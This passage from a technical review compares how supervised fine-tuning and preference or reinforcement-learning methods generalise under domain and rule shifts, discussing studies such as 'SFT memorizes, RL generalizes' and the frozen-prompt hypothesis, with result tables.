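Best-of-16 answered 74% of the harmful requests in DataAdvisor, while PPO answered only 2%. Best-of-N can choose only among answers the SFT model writes, and the SFT model nearly always complied. PPO changed the model so that it wrote refusals. Choosing answers with a good reward model may therefore be enough when the SFT model already produces some good ones, as with summaries, but not when it seldom produces any.

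The averages favour PPO and DPO over SFT, but the difference reflects the training data at least as much as the method. The SFT model had seen no safety data, while the later methods trained on about 10,800 safety examples as well as ordinary instructions. The "in-distribution" harmful prompts were therefore in-distribution only for the later methods. Janiak and colleagues say they chose this design to isolate the effect of adding safety preferences.

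PPO's advantage disappears without the two qualities measured on harmful prompts. The average gap across factuality and conciseness is 13 points for SFT and 12 for PPO on AlpacaEval, and 1 point for SFT and 5 for PPO on Sequential Instructions.

The factuality scores, which measure how accurate and complete an answer is, are also less favourable to PPO than the text of the paper suggests. PPO's score fell further than SFT's, from 77.6% in distribution to 58.9% on AlpacaEval, compared with a fall from 74.0% to 60.5% for SFT, although Janiak and colleagues write that SFT generalised worst in factuality. DPO and KTO did better, at about 66% and 67%. The SFT model lost no factuality on Sequential Instructions, so something other than factuality probably put SFT behind on those prompts in the earlier study.

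The comparison among PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO is sounder because all four used the same combined dataset. Refusals generalised to new kinds of harmful request much better with PPO and DPO than with ORPO. Janiak and colleagues suggest that the SFT term in ORPO's loss may be responsible.

They repeated part of the study on Qwen2, a later model from Alibaba, without PPO or best-of-N. This time SFT had the smallest average gap on both shifts (12.0 and 8.3 points), narrowly ahead of ORPO, KTO and DPO. But the average is misleading here because gains on some measures offset losses on others. The SFT model's factuality score rose 13 points on the first shift and 32 on the second, while its safety score fell 42 and 64.

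### The same shift on newer models

LLaMA 7B dates from early 2023, and its successors have had far more pretraining. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) repeated the Reddit-to-news test on Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Both models are still small, but they are much closer to current practice.

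They included group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm best known from RLVR. It samples a group of $G$ answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

GRPO raises the probability of answers with a positive $A_i$ and lowers it for those with a negative $A_i$. In this experiment the rewards came from a reward model trained on preferences, so GRPO was a form of RLHF. The table shows how often GPT-5-nano preferred Llama 3.1 8B's summary to the human reference. In the last four rows, a larger "teacher" model wrote the summaries used for SFT, and DPO treated each teacher summary as better than the original human one.

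| Training after the base model | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| SFT on Reddit | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| SFT, then DPO, on Reddit | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| SFT, then PPO, on Reddit | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO, on Reddit | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| SFT on teacher's Reddit summaries | 72.4% | 44.2% | 28.3 |
| The same, then DPO | 90.5% | 62.9% | 27.6 |
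| SFT on teacher's news summaries | 95.7% | 83.4% | 12.3 |
| The same, then DPO | 95.8% | 78.5% | 17.3 |

All three preference methods raised the win rate on news by more than 20 points over SFT, though none of them used news in training. This is the best evidence in the section that preference training generalises beyond its training data.

Judging the methods by their gaps would lead to a quite different conclusion. DPO has a larger gap than SFT because it improved even more on Reddit than on news. PPO lost 15 points on Reddit compared with the SFT model it started from, so its negative gap is not a sign of excellent generalisation. Karouzos and colleagues partly attribute this loss to PPO's unstable training. GRPO is the only method with both a small gap and no loss on Reddit.

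The rows with teacher summaries come closer to a fair comparison, because SFT and DPO used the same teacher answers. DPO raised the news win rate by 19 points when those answers summarised Reddit posts, but lowered it by 5 when they summarised news. On this evidence, preference training helps most when the example answers come from a different domain than the test, and is unnecessary when there are good examples from the test domain. Even without a teacher, SFT on a mixture of Reddit posts and news reached 57.3% on news, about the same as the preference methods with Reddit data alone.

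The pattern did not hold for OLMo 3 7B. With training on Reddit only, the model's gap was 4 points after SFT, 1 after DPO, 7 after PPO and 8 after GRPO. Its win rates on news were all within about 4 points of one another. So neither the large benefit on news nor the smaller gap with reinforcement learning held for both models.

Preference training had little advantage on two other tasks. When Karouzos and colleagues trained models to answer engineering questions and tested them on cooking questions, most gaps were close to zero, whatever the method. In a safety test, models trained on cybercrime examples received requests involving violence. After GRPO with a reward model trained only on cybercrime, Llama 3.1 8B responded safely to 39.5% of these requests, about the same as with SFT.

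### Three reasons for doubt

The judge may reward style. Kirk and colleagues checked GPT-4 against existing human comparisons, and it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. But a judge can agree with people fairly often and still lean towards one method. They also had people judge 25 prompts from each summarisation test set, with two people for each answer. These are the win rates against the reference:

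| Judge | Model | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | SFT | 40% | 8% | 32 |
| GPT-4 | RLHF | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| People | SFT | 40% | 30% | 10 |
| People | RLHF | 48% | 30% | 18 |

SFT generalised worse than RLHF when GPT-4 judged the outputs, but when people judged them, the two were equal on news and RLHF had the larger generalisation gap. The sample is too small to establish that the human ordering is right (16 points is only four prompts). Still, it is the study's only direct human evidence on how the two methods generalise, and it doesn't support the claim that RLHF generalises better.

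Length is one likely source of bias. Janiak and colleagues note that AlpacaFarm's PPO model, which the earlier study used, strongly tends to give long answers. If GPT-4 prefers fuller answers, this would help the model most on prompts with several parts, where RLHF did best. Automatic judges are also least dependable on conciseness. In Janiak and colleagues' study, people agreed with the judge on 98% of safety verdicts but only 63% of conciseness verdicts.

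Judges can also miss stylistic faults. When Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the teacher's news summaries, the model often fitted unrelated articles to one template, beginning with "The article discusses" and ending with what the article recommends. The full pattern appeared in about 10% of its summaries and 0.2% of human ones, yet models trained this way had the highest win rates. On the cooking questions, models trained on engineering answers often replied like engineers. A judge told to penalise this gave win rates that were 3.0 points lower for SFT and 3.8 lower for DPO, so the ordinary judge had overrated both methods by about the same amount.

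The two stages also use different data: SFT has only answers to imitate, while the preference stage adds thousands of human judgements. In the instruction-following experiment, the SFT model was trained to imitate text-davinci-003, and the judge then compared its answers with those of text-davinci-003. A perfect imitator would win about half of these comparisons, but a model trained on preferences isn't limited to that rate.

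Finally, the RLHF model is the SFT model with more training, so the comparison shows only that SFT followed by RLHF usually beats SFT alone. To test whether RLHF also beats a second round of SFT, researchers would need to give both equally good data and the same amount of compute.

### The cost in variety

Better average answers can come with less variety. To measure it, Kirk and colleagues sampled $K = 16$ summaries for each of 500 posts. For variety of meaning, they turned each summary into a vector $e_i$ with a sentence-embedding model and computed

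$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Sixteen summaries with the same meaning score close to 0. Variety of wording was measured by counting distinct short word sequences, with a correction for length. Logical variety was measured by using a classifier to check how often sentences contradict or imply one another.

With LLaMA 7B, summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning after RLHF than after SFT, but had about the same logical variety. The drop was extreme for the largest OPT model, where variety of meaning fell from 0.45 to 0.06 and variety of wording from 0.79 to 0.07. Summaries of different posts also became somewhat more alike after RLHF on LLaMA 7B. Best-of-16 did not have this effect on wording or meaning, so the reward model alone can't explain it. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in the instruction-following models, perhaps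 because their measures suit short texts.

They expected a stronger KL penalty to restore variety by keeping the model closer to the SFT model. In runs with $\beta$ from 0.01 to 1.0, a stronger penalty made the answers less varied and generally worse. This conflicts with the exact solution of the RLHF objective, which approaches the SFT model as $\beta$ grows. So some of the lost variety probably comes from how PPO optimises in practice rather than from the objective.

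DPO also reduces variety of meaning. On Llama 3.1 8B, Karouzos and colleagues measured it at 0.46 after SFT on Reddit and 0.24 after DPO.

But preference training is not always the main cause. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested OLMo 3 7B after each training stage on 15 tasks. The Think version, which writes out its reasoning, and the Instruct version, which answers directly, both went through SFT, DPO and then RLVR. A third version, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to RLVR. The table shows how much each stage changed the variety of meaning in the model's outputs, as a share of the base model's variety.

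| Version | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Almost all of Think's loss of variety came during SFT, when it learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by only two models. Instruct's SFT data came from more sources, and DPO then removed more of the remaining variety. Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think SFT model and recovered some of the variety that model had lost, so SFT can also increase variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data strongly affect which stage reduces variety. RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety but was much less accurate, solving 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

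Losing variety isn't always bad, because removing wrong answers also reduces variety. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% of the loss remained, so most of it came from removing mistakes. On IFEval, which tests precise instructions, 83% remained, and on mathematics 57–64%. Creative writing has no wrong answers in this sense. Stories from the Think and Instruct models beat the base model's more than 97% of the time, but had about 63% less variety in meaning.

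The prompt format that SFT teaches can also make a model's answers less varied, even before preference training. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) compared full chat templates with bare instructions on models including the SFT-only version of Tülu 3 8B. On eight of nine tasks, that model's answers were less varied with the template than without it. For short story completion, semantic diversity was 0.39 with the template and 0.56 without.

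## The case from changed rules: "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

When a language model judges summaries or chat answers, its bias towards a certain length or style can make the model being tested appear to generalise. Chu and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing two tasks in which a program can check the answer. They changed a rule of each task between training and testing, and summarised their findings as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", where "RL" means RLVR.

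### A card game and a walk through New York

In the card game, GeneralPoints, the model receives four playing cards and has to write a formula that uses each card's number once and equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt includes the new rule. For an ace, a three, a king and a six, one solution under the training rule is (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1). Under the test rule the king counts as 13, and one solution is (6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3.

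The test changes the arithmetic as well as the rule. Every test hand contains at least one face card, so the model has to calculate with numbers above 10, which never appeared in training. A model could therefore apply the new rule perfectly and still get the arithmetic wrong.

In the navigation task, V-IRL, the model follows written directions through the streets of real cities, deciding at each point whether to go forward, turn or stop. In training it names each turn by compass direction, such as "north" or "southwest", but in the test it must use relative directions, such as "left" or "slightly right". Both tasks have a text version and an image version, in which the model must recognise the cards or landmarks in pictures.

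Chu and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that takes text and images, and gave it an initial round of SFT on each task. They then continued training from that checkpoint with either more SFT or RL using PPO, with the same amount of compute for each. Each SFT example paired a prompt with one expert answer.

In the RL runs, a verifier scored each answer and returned a short message, for example that the formula was incorrect. The model then tried again with its earlier answers and the messages in its prompt, up to five times per hand. It earned 5 points for a correct formula. It lost 1 point for a legal formula that did not equal 24, 2 for one with numbers not on the cards, and 3 for any other illegal formula. In the test, a hand counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

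### Results under the new rules

The table shows performance under the rule the model had not trained on. Card scores are the share of hands solved, and navigation scores are the share of individual steps on which the model chose the right action.

| Task | Shared starting point | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
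| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

More SFT made the model worse than its starting point on all four tests, and RL made it better. The fall from SFT was largest in text navigation. Chu and colleagues show a typical failure, in which the model turned "northwest" although the prompt allowed only left and right turns.

It's less clear that this is memorisation in the paper's own sense of near-exact copying. The test routes came from the same 1,000 New York routes used for training, so the model may have been repeating an action it had memorised for that street corner. It may equally have worked out the direction afresh and named it in the old vocabulary, and it would score zero either way.

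RL raised the model's success rate on the card game only slightly, from 11.5% to 15.0%. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025), which reran the experiment, tested on 234 hands. If Chu and colleagues used the same number, the rise is eight more hands, with a standard error of about two points on each score. The fall to 3.4% after SFT is 19 fewer hands, which is much harder to attribute to chance. RL improved all four scores, so it probably did help, but the card game results mainly show that SFT did harm.

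Results on the image version of navigation need similar caution, because a model that gets 45% of steps right will almost never complete a ten-step route. Under the new rule, neither method completed more than 1% of routes.

The card prompts that Chu and colleagues print as examples of the test also contain conflicting rules. The task description gives the new values for the face cards, but the description of the output format still counts them as 10. If the real test prompts contained both rules, a model that used the old one was not simply ignoring its instructions. The conflict may only be a mistake in the printed examples. Later researchers found the same collapse after SFT with a template that inserts the same rule in both places.

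### New colours and new cities

RL's largest gains came when the rule stayed the same and the pictures changed. Chu and colleagues trained the model on black cards and tested it on red ones. The share of hands solved rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with RL and fell to 13.7% with more SFT. They also tested the navigation model trained on New York on a benchmark of 18 routes in nine cities. Its score rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with RL, against a previous best of 44.0%, and fell to 11.1% with SFT. Those scores would correspond to a rise from 3 routes to 14 with RL and a fall to 2 with SFT.

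These results are harder to explain by a model still applying an old rule, because the rules had not changed. But on the image version of the card game, SFT had trouble learning as well as generalising, and did poorly even on its own training distribution. Chu and colleagues tried ten more SFT runs with different learning rates and different parts of the network frozen, and none showed a rising trend beyond 30%.

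The model got better at recognising the cards as RL went on and worse as SFT went on. Chu and colleagues suspect that the SFT loss concentrates on the reasoning tokens, which far outnumber the tokens that name the cards. They attribute the improvement under RL to its outcome-based reward. But the reward for this version also deducted 1.5 points whenever the model misread the cards, so RL received a direct signal about recognition as well as about the final formula.

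### What the RL result depended on

RL's gain under the new card rule depended heavily on the number of attempts. Chu and colleagues trained with 1, 3, 5 or 10 verification steps per hand, using the same compute each time, and RL raised the score by 0.48, 2.15, 2.99 and 5.99 points respectively. So RL's advantage in this game came largely from a set-up with feedback and retries, and a single-attempt version would hardly have supported the claim in the paper's title. Extra attempts may also have raised the score by giving the model more chances to find a correct formula.

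The SFT data had contained only correct first answers, so Chu and colleagues tested whether SFT would do better with examples of failure. They added wrong attempts and the verifier's messages to the SFT prompts. Performance under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that memorisation comes from the nature of SFT and not from its data. The experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because it varied the attempts in the training data but not the card rule.

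RL also failed outright in two situations. In one, Chu and colleagues skipped the initial SFT on the text card game, and no run improved. The model wrote long, unstructured responses, in one case starting a Python program to search for the formula, so the verifier had nothing to score. Chu and colleagues call the starting model a base model, but the model named in their released code is Llama-3.2-Vision-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. The failure shows only that this model needed examples of the game's answer format before RL. Chu and colleagues write in the notes to the code that other models might not need them.

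The other failure began from a navigation checkpoint with far too much SFT, which chose the right action on less than 1% of steps under the new rule. RL did not restore its performance, which is unsurprising because RL also trained on the old rule. A model that always answers with compass directions can get full reward under that rule, so the training does not discourage it from doing so.

### A prompt that never changed

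A reply came within the year from Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (not the group that devised the URIAL prompt). They blame the training prompts. Every SFT example for the card game contained the same sentence about face cards, so that sentence never helped to predict the answer. Write $c_0$ for the fixed rule and $h$ for the hand, which varies. SFT then raises the probability of the example answer $y$ under

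$$\pi_\theta(y \mid h, c_0)$$

and the loss has no term for any other rule $c'$. A model that ignores the rule and looks only at the cards does just as well in training as one that applies the rule. Lin and colleagues call this the frozen-prompt hypothesis.

They tested it on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them. The Sokoban training prompts used the commands up, down, left and right on a 6 × 6 grid with one box. The test prompts renamed the commands, for instance as A, B, C and D. The two models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

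A model may fail because it can't solve the puzzle, or because it solves it but answers in the wrong vocabulary. To separate these failures, Lin and colleagues measured format validity, the share of answers that obey the form and rules in the prompt, whether or not they are correct. In Sokoban with numbered commands, an answer is valid if it uses only 1, 2, 3 or 4. In the card game, it is valid if it gives the face cards their stated values and contains a legal formula. Validity began high and dropped rapidly during SFT, except for Qwen on the card game, where it stayed moderate. The models could follow the new rules before training but lost that ability during SFT.

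Low validity doesn't show what the models were doing instead, so Lin and colleagues built what they call a fake environment, in which the prompt contains the new rule but the scorer uses the old one. For example, when the prompt lists numbered commands, the scorer still accepts only "up", "down", "left" and "right". A model that follows its instructions should fail, while one that has learned to ignore them should do as well as it did in training.

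After ordinary SFT, Qwen solved 93% of the fake Sokoban puzzles and Llama 90%, close to their scores of 98% and 92% on the training version. On the fake card game, Llama scored 68%, against 71% with the training rule. So in three of the four cases, the model still had the skill but was applying it under the old rule. Qwen on the card game is again the exception. It scored 1% in the fake environment and solved 23% of hands when face cards counted as 5, so it was partly following the rule it was given and failing for other reasons.

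Fine-tuning on a fixed prompt can make a model less sensitive to how the prompt is worded. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, fine-tuned models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using a single instruction throughout, and then reworded the instruction. For Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, SFT cut the variation in performance across wordings by 54–71%. At 8 billion weights there was no clear change. This is compatible with the frozen-prompt hypothesis, because a model that ignores its instruction would be unaffected by a paraphrase and would go wrong only when the instruction's meaning changed.

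### Varied rules and written reasoning

If the failure comes from using the same prompt throughout training, varying the prompt should prevent it. For Sokoban, Lin and colleagues replaced the four commands in each training example with random words and defined them in the prompt. For the card game, they trained on several sets of values for the face cards, such as all counting as 8, or counting as 7, 8 and 9. They also tried training on chain-of-thought examples, whose answers include the reasoning. A model already trained with RL on these tasks wrote those examples.

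The card results are below, with Qwen's score before the slash and Llama's after it. All figures are percentages of hands solved.

| Training | Training rule | Face cards all 5 | Face cards 11, 12, 13 | Numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 61 / 71 | 23 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 68 |
| SFT, varied prompts | 78 / 82 | 71 / 64 | 7 / 6 | 3 / 4 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
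| SFT, chain of thought | 95 / 96 | 90 / 91 | 86 / 86 | 80 / 80 | 26 / 18 | 0 / 0 |
| SFT, both | 96 / 97 | 93 / 93 | 89 / 89 | 84 / 82 | 29 / 23 | 0 / 0 |
| RL | 93 / 92 | 80 / 87 | 80 / 76 | 69 / 65 | 22 / 37 | 5 / 0 |

With varied prompts, Llama went from 0% to 64% when face cards counted as 5, although no training prompt had used that value. But when face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, the test that Chu and colleagues used, varied prompts alone reached only 7% and 6%. Lin and colleagues' own card-game results therefore don't support their claim that prompt diversity effectively resolves the failures in the earlier study.

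The likely reason is that face-card values of 11, 12 and 13 require arithmetic with numbers outside the range the model has practised, while 5 and 7 stay within it. Models did just as poorly on numbers from 14 to 19 when the face-card rule was unchanged. The original card test therefore combined a new rule with unfamiliar numbers, and a model had to handle both to score at all. Adding chain of thought was enough for models to overcome both difficulties, and it raised the score to 86% for each model on a single fixed prompt.

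In Sokoban, renaming the commands doesn't make the puzzle any harder, so the effect of the rule is easier to see.

| Training | Training commands | Letters as commands | Arbitrary symbols | Two boxes | Two boxes, 10 × 10 grid | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 / 92 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 35 / 30 | 19 / 8 | 93 / 90 |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91 / 91 | 92 / 89 | 84 / 85 | 33 / 18 | 9 / 12 | 0 / 0 |
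| SFT, chain of thought | 100 / 99 | 73 / 32 | 22 / 21 | 57 / 58 | 28 / 24 | 3 / 32 |
| SFT, both | 100 / 99 | 97 / 95 | 100 / 99 | 58 / 58 | 40 / 30 | 0 / 0 |
| RL | 90 / 43 | 76 / 18 | 55 / 10 | 36 / 5 | 10 / 2 | 0 / 0 |

Here varied prompts nearly closed the gap without any reinforcement learning or written reasoning. With letters as commands, success rose from zero to about 90%, and the score in the fake environment fell to zero. Varied prompts didn't help on harder puzzles with a second box, but chain of thought raised Qwen from 35% to 57% and Llama from 30% to 58%. The two changes to the data fixed different problems, and models trained with both did best on almost every test.

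Lin and colleagues also tried to protect rule-following by penalising SFT for moving the model away from its starting point, but this worked clearly less well than varying the prompt. With a strong penalty on changes to the weights, Llama's success with arbitrary symbols rose from 0% to 67%, but its score with the training commands dropped from 92% to 77%. On the card game, the same kind of penalty reduced performance under the training rules far more and improved it less under changed rules.

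The tables do not establish that SFT generalises better than RL. After RL, Llama solved only 43% of Sokoban puzzles with the training commands, so that run had not learned the basic game, and its low scores elsewhere are weak evidence about generalisation. On five-card hands, Llama scored 37% after RL, against 23% for the best SFT model. Lin and colleagues also picked each method's best checkpoint by its average score on these same tests, which a developer facing an unknown rule change could not do.

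### What reinforcement learning added

The RL models in both studies also trained on a fixed rule, so a frozen prompt explains how SFT went wrong but not why RL mostly avoided the same mistake. Some of RL's success in the study by Lin and colleagues may come from reasoning, since they began RL with ten steps of SFT on chain-of-thought examples. Qwen is the closest comparison, because it learned Sokoban reasonably well under both methods. On the fixed prompt, RL and SFT with chain of thought did about equally well with letters as commands (76% for RL and 73% for SFT). RL did worse than SFT with numbers (69% against 80%) and much better with arbitrary symbols (55% against 22%). These results are some evidence that RL has an advantage, but the advantage isn't consistent.

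Another possibility is that RL repaired damage done by SFT. Jin and colleagues saved the Llama model at many points during SFT on the card game and tested each version under the new rule. Accuracy under the new rule peaked early and then declined, even as accuracy under the training rule kept rising. An early draft of the work, *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), reports new-rule accuracy of 17.5% at the peak, 9.0% at the end of SFT and 15.4% after RL. RL therefore restored most of the accuracy that SFT had first gained and then lost, which can look like new generalisation when the comparison starts at the end of SFT.

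Jin and colleagues conclude that RL rarely beats the best SFT checkpoint, which is a little too firm for this task. With 234 hands, 17.5% and 15.4% differ by only five hands, and picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates the peak. RL also has a practical advantage, because neither the training loss nor the score under the old rule shows when to stop SFT. Early in SFT, formatting errors levelled off by checkpoint 50, but accuracy under the new rule kept rising until checkpoint 140. Jin and colleagues attribute this to better arithmetic, so SFT taught more than the format of the answer.

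The same pattern appeared more weakly outside the games. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on reasoning examples and then with RL on mathematics problems. The model's average score on six other benchmarks was 55.3 at the best SFT checkpoint, 51.1 at the end of SFT and 54.6 after RL.

In some settings RL clearly improves on the model it started from. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes models trained on one task about their own behaviour and tested on others. All three recipes that included SFT ended below the untrained model on the combined score, and all three that used only RL ended above it. Adding RL after SFT recovered much of the loss but still scored below RL alone. The paper's explanation, which is close to the frozen-prompt one, is that SFT pulled the models towards a single answer format. The other tests required different formats, so strict scoring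 counted much of the SFT-trained models' output as gibberish.

The amount of data also affects the comparison. Chu and colleagues matched compute, but RL lets a model try many answers to each prompt, while their SFT data had only one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per prompt scored lower than RL, but SFT matched RL when it used as many sampled answers, about 138,000 including wrong ones. A mixture with 90% of the answers from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger model scored higher still. SFT could therefore teach reasoning that generalises, though the best mixture relied on RL to produce most of its examples.

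Some of the differences in that study again look like failures of format. After SFT on one answer per prompt from the larger model, Qwen scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, where guessing would give about 10%. The RL-trained model scored 45.7%. A model that had only failed to generalise its reasoning would still score near the guessing rate, so the scorer probably received no usable answer from the SFT model on most questions.

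## The case that example answers generalise under the right conditions

Years before the term RLVR existed, researchers had good evidence that SFT can generalise. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) sorted 62 existing datasets into twelve types of task, such as translation and reading comprehension, and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. They held out one type at a time, fine-tuned a 137-billion-weight Google base model on the rest, and tested it on the held-out type. The fine-tuned model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, with no worked examples in either model's prompt.

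This generalisation depended on the training data and the size of the model. Scores on held-out tasks rose as Wei and colleagues added more types of task to the training mix. Models trained on the same data without the written instructions did much worse. In models with 8 billion weights or fewer, instruction tuning lowered scores on held-out tasks.

FLAN learned from dozens of tasks. The current dispute is about whether models that learn from a single subject, usually mathematics, also get better at others.

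### Mathematics training that helped and mathematics training that hurt

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first surveyed more than 20 public reasoning models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*. Models tuned with RL tended to carry their gains in mathematics over to other fields, while models tuned with SFT often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning. Public models differ in many ways besides the training method, so the researchers then ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model from Alibaba.

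Both methods used the same mathematics problems. For SFT, the larger Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions, and Huan and colleagues kept those with the right final answer. They made one set of solutions with Qwen3-32B's "thinking" mode on, which produces a long chain of thought, and one with it off. For RL, they used GRPO and rewarded correct final answers, so this was RLVR. Each figure below is the average of four tests, in percent.

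| Type of test | Base model | SFT, thinking on | SFT, thinking off | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, healthcare) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning (conversation, instructions, common sense, spotting false claims) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

The paper gives RL an average of 60.0 in the second row, but the four scores average 51.0. RL still scores highest in every row. SFT also improved reasoning outside mathematics on average, but not in programming, where the thinking-on model's score fell from 29.7% to 21.9% while the RL model's rose to 40.6%. The largest losses after SFT were on tasks that need little reasoning.

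Huan and colleagues summarise such results with a transferability index:

$$\text{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain on other tests}}{\text{average relative gain on mathematics}}$$

A positive index means that the gains carried over, but its size is hard to interpret. On other reasoning, the thinking-off SFT model has an index of 741.5 and the RL model only 79.6, although the RL model's scores are higher. The SFT model gained little in mathematics, which makes the denominator small, and its planning score rose from 10.7% to 69.3%, which makes the numerator large. All three trained models improved by a similar amount in planning, though none had trained on it. The base model may have scored low only because its answers weren't in a form the scorer accepted.

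Some of the losses are suspect for the same reason. In HaluEval, the model must reply yes or no when asked whether a given answer contains false information. Guessing should get roughly half of the questions right, yet Huan and colleagues report 2.3% for the thinking-on SFT model. A model that had merely become worse at spotting falsehoods would not score that low, so the scorer probably found no usable reply in most of its output. In later work, SFT on the same base model with the same teacher gave a score of 72.8%.

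However, bad scoring can't explain all of the harm. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the thinking-on model's score fell from 69.2% to 42.3%, while the score after RL was 70.0%. An independent experiment has reproduced the drop.

### One pass over the data or eight

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, repeated the SFT half of the experiment and then extended it. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions by Qwen3-32B, all with correct final answers. After one pass over the data, the model was much better at mathematics, but its IFEval score fell from 64.2% to 54.3%. With a lower learning rate, the score fell to 40.5% and the model got no better at science questions. These results are close to what Huan and colleagues had found.

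They then trained for eight passes and tested the model along the way. These are averages over three training runs, in percent.

| Test | Base model | Step 20 | Step 80 (one pass) | Step 640 (eight passes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 14.7 | 24.3 | 48.3 | 66.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 41.8 | 29.3 | 46.1 | 63.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.5 | 15.5 | 42.0 | 54.5 |
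| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | 61.8 | 40.8 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 64.2 | 35.6 | 58.2 | 68.4 |

Most scores dipped sharply and then recovered to well above the base model's level. Anyone who stopped at step 20, a quarter of the way through the first pass, would have concluded that SFT on mathematics damages the model. After one full pass, only IFEval was still below its starting level, but the gains in science and programming were small.

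The length of the answers suggests that some of the apparent loss of ability at the bottom of the dip occurred because the model had learned to write at length before it learned to finish. On MMLU-Pro, the base model's answers averaged about 900 tokens. At step 20 they averaged 27,300, against a limit of 32,768, so the model must often have reached the limit before giving an answer. By step 640 the average had fallen to 4,100.

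Ren and colleagues found that repeating examples helped, which counts against the view that SFT memorises. They compared eight passes over 2,500 examples with one pass over 20,000, using the same number of training steps and the same batch size. The model trained on fewer examples scored 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, and the other scored 46.8%. Overfitting appeared when they doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and trained for 16 passes, and scores then fell on most tests, including mathematics.

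Training on solutions written by DeepSeek R1 gave similar results, and so did training on programming problems instead of mathematics. But when Ren and colleagues trained IBM's Granite-4.1-8B-Base on the mathematics examples, its IFEval score dropped early and only partly recovered, ending at 42.3%, down from 55.2% before training, while its programming score rose from 7.8% to 43.8%.

Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same problems for the same number of steps. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, scoring 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond against 51.2% for the better of two GRPO runs. This is weak evidence against RL, because the GRPO runs reached at most 19.7% on AIME24, while Huan and colleagues got 55.7% with RL from the same base model. Ren and colleagues warn against reading the result as a general ranking, because the total compute was not equal and GRPO is sensitive to reward design.

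### What the examples have to contain

To find out which part of the examples mattered, Ren and colleagues trained the same model on four datasets of about 20,000 examples each. The first was the mathematics set described above. The second kept only the final written-up solution from each of those answers, without the long reasoning before it. The third paired the same problems with short human-written solutions of mixed quality. The fourth replaced the mathematics problems with rounds of Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target, and used long solutions written by Qwen3-32B.

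| Training examples | AIME24 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 44.1 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 66.0 | 63.3 | 55.1 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics, final solution only | 17.0 | 48.3 | 40.3 | 71.7 |
| Mathematics, human-written | 14.0 | 38.4 | 20.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, long reasoning | 41.7 | 53.0 | 43.8 | 61.3 |

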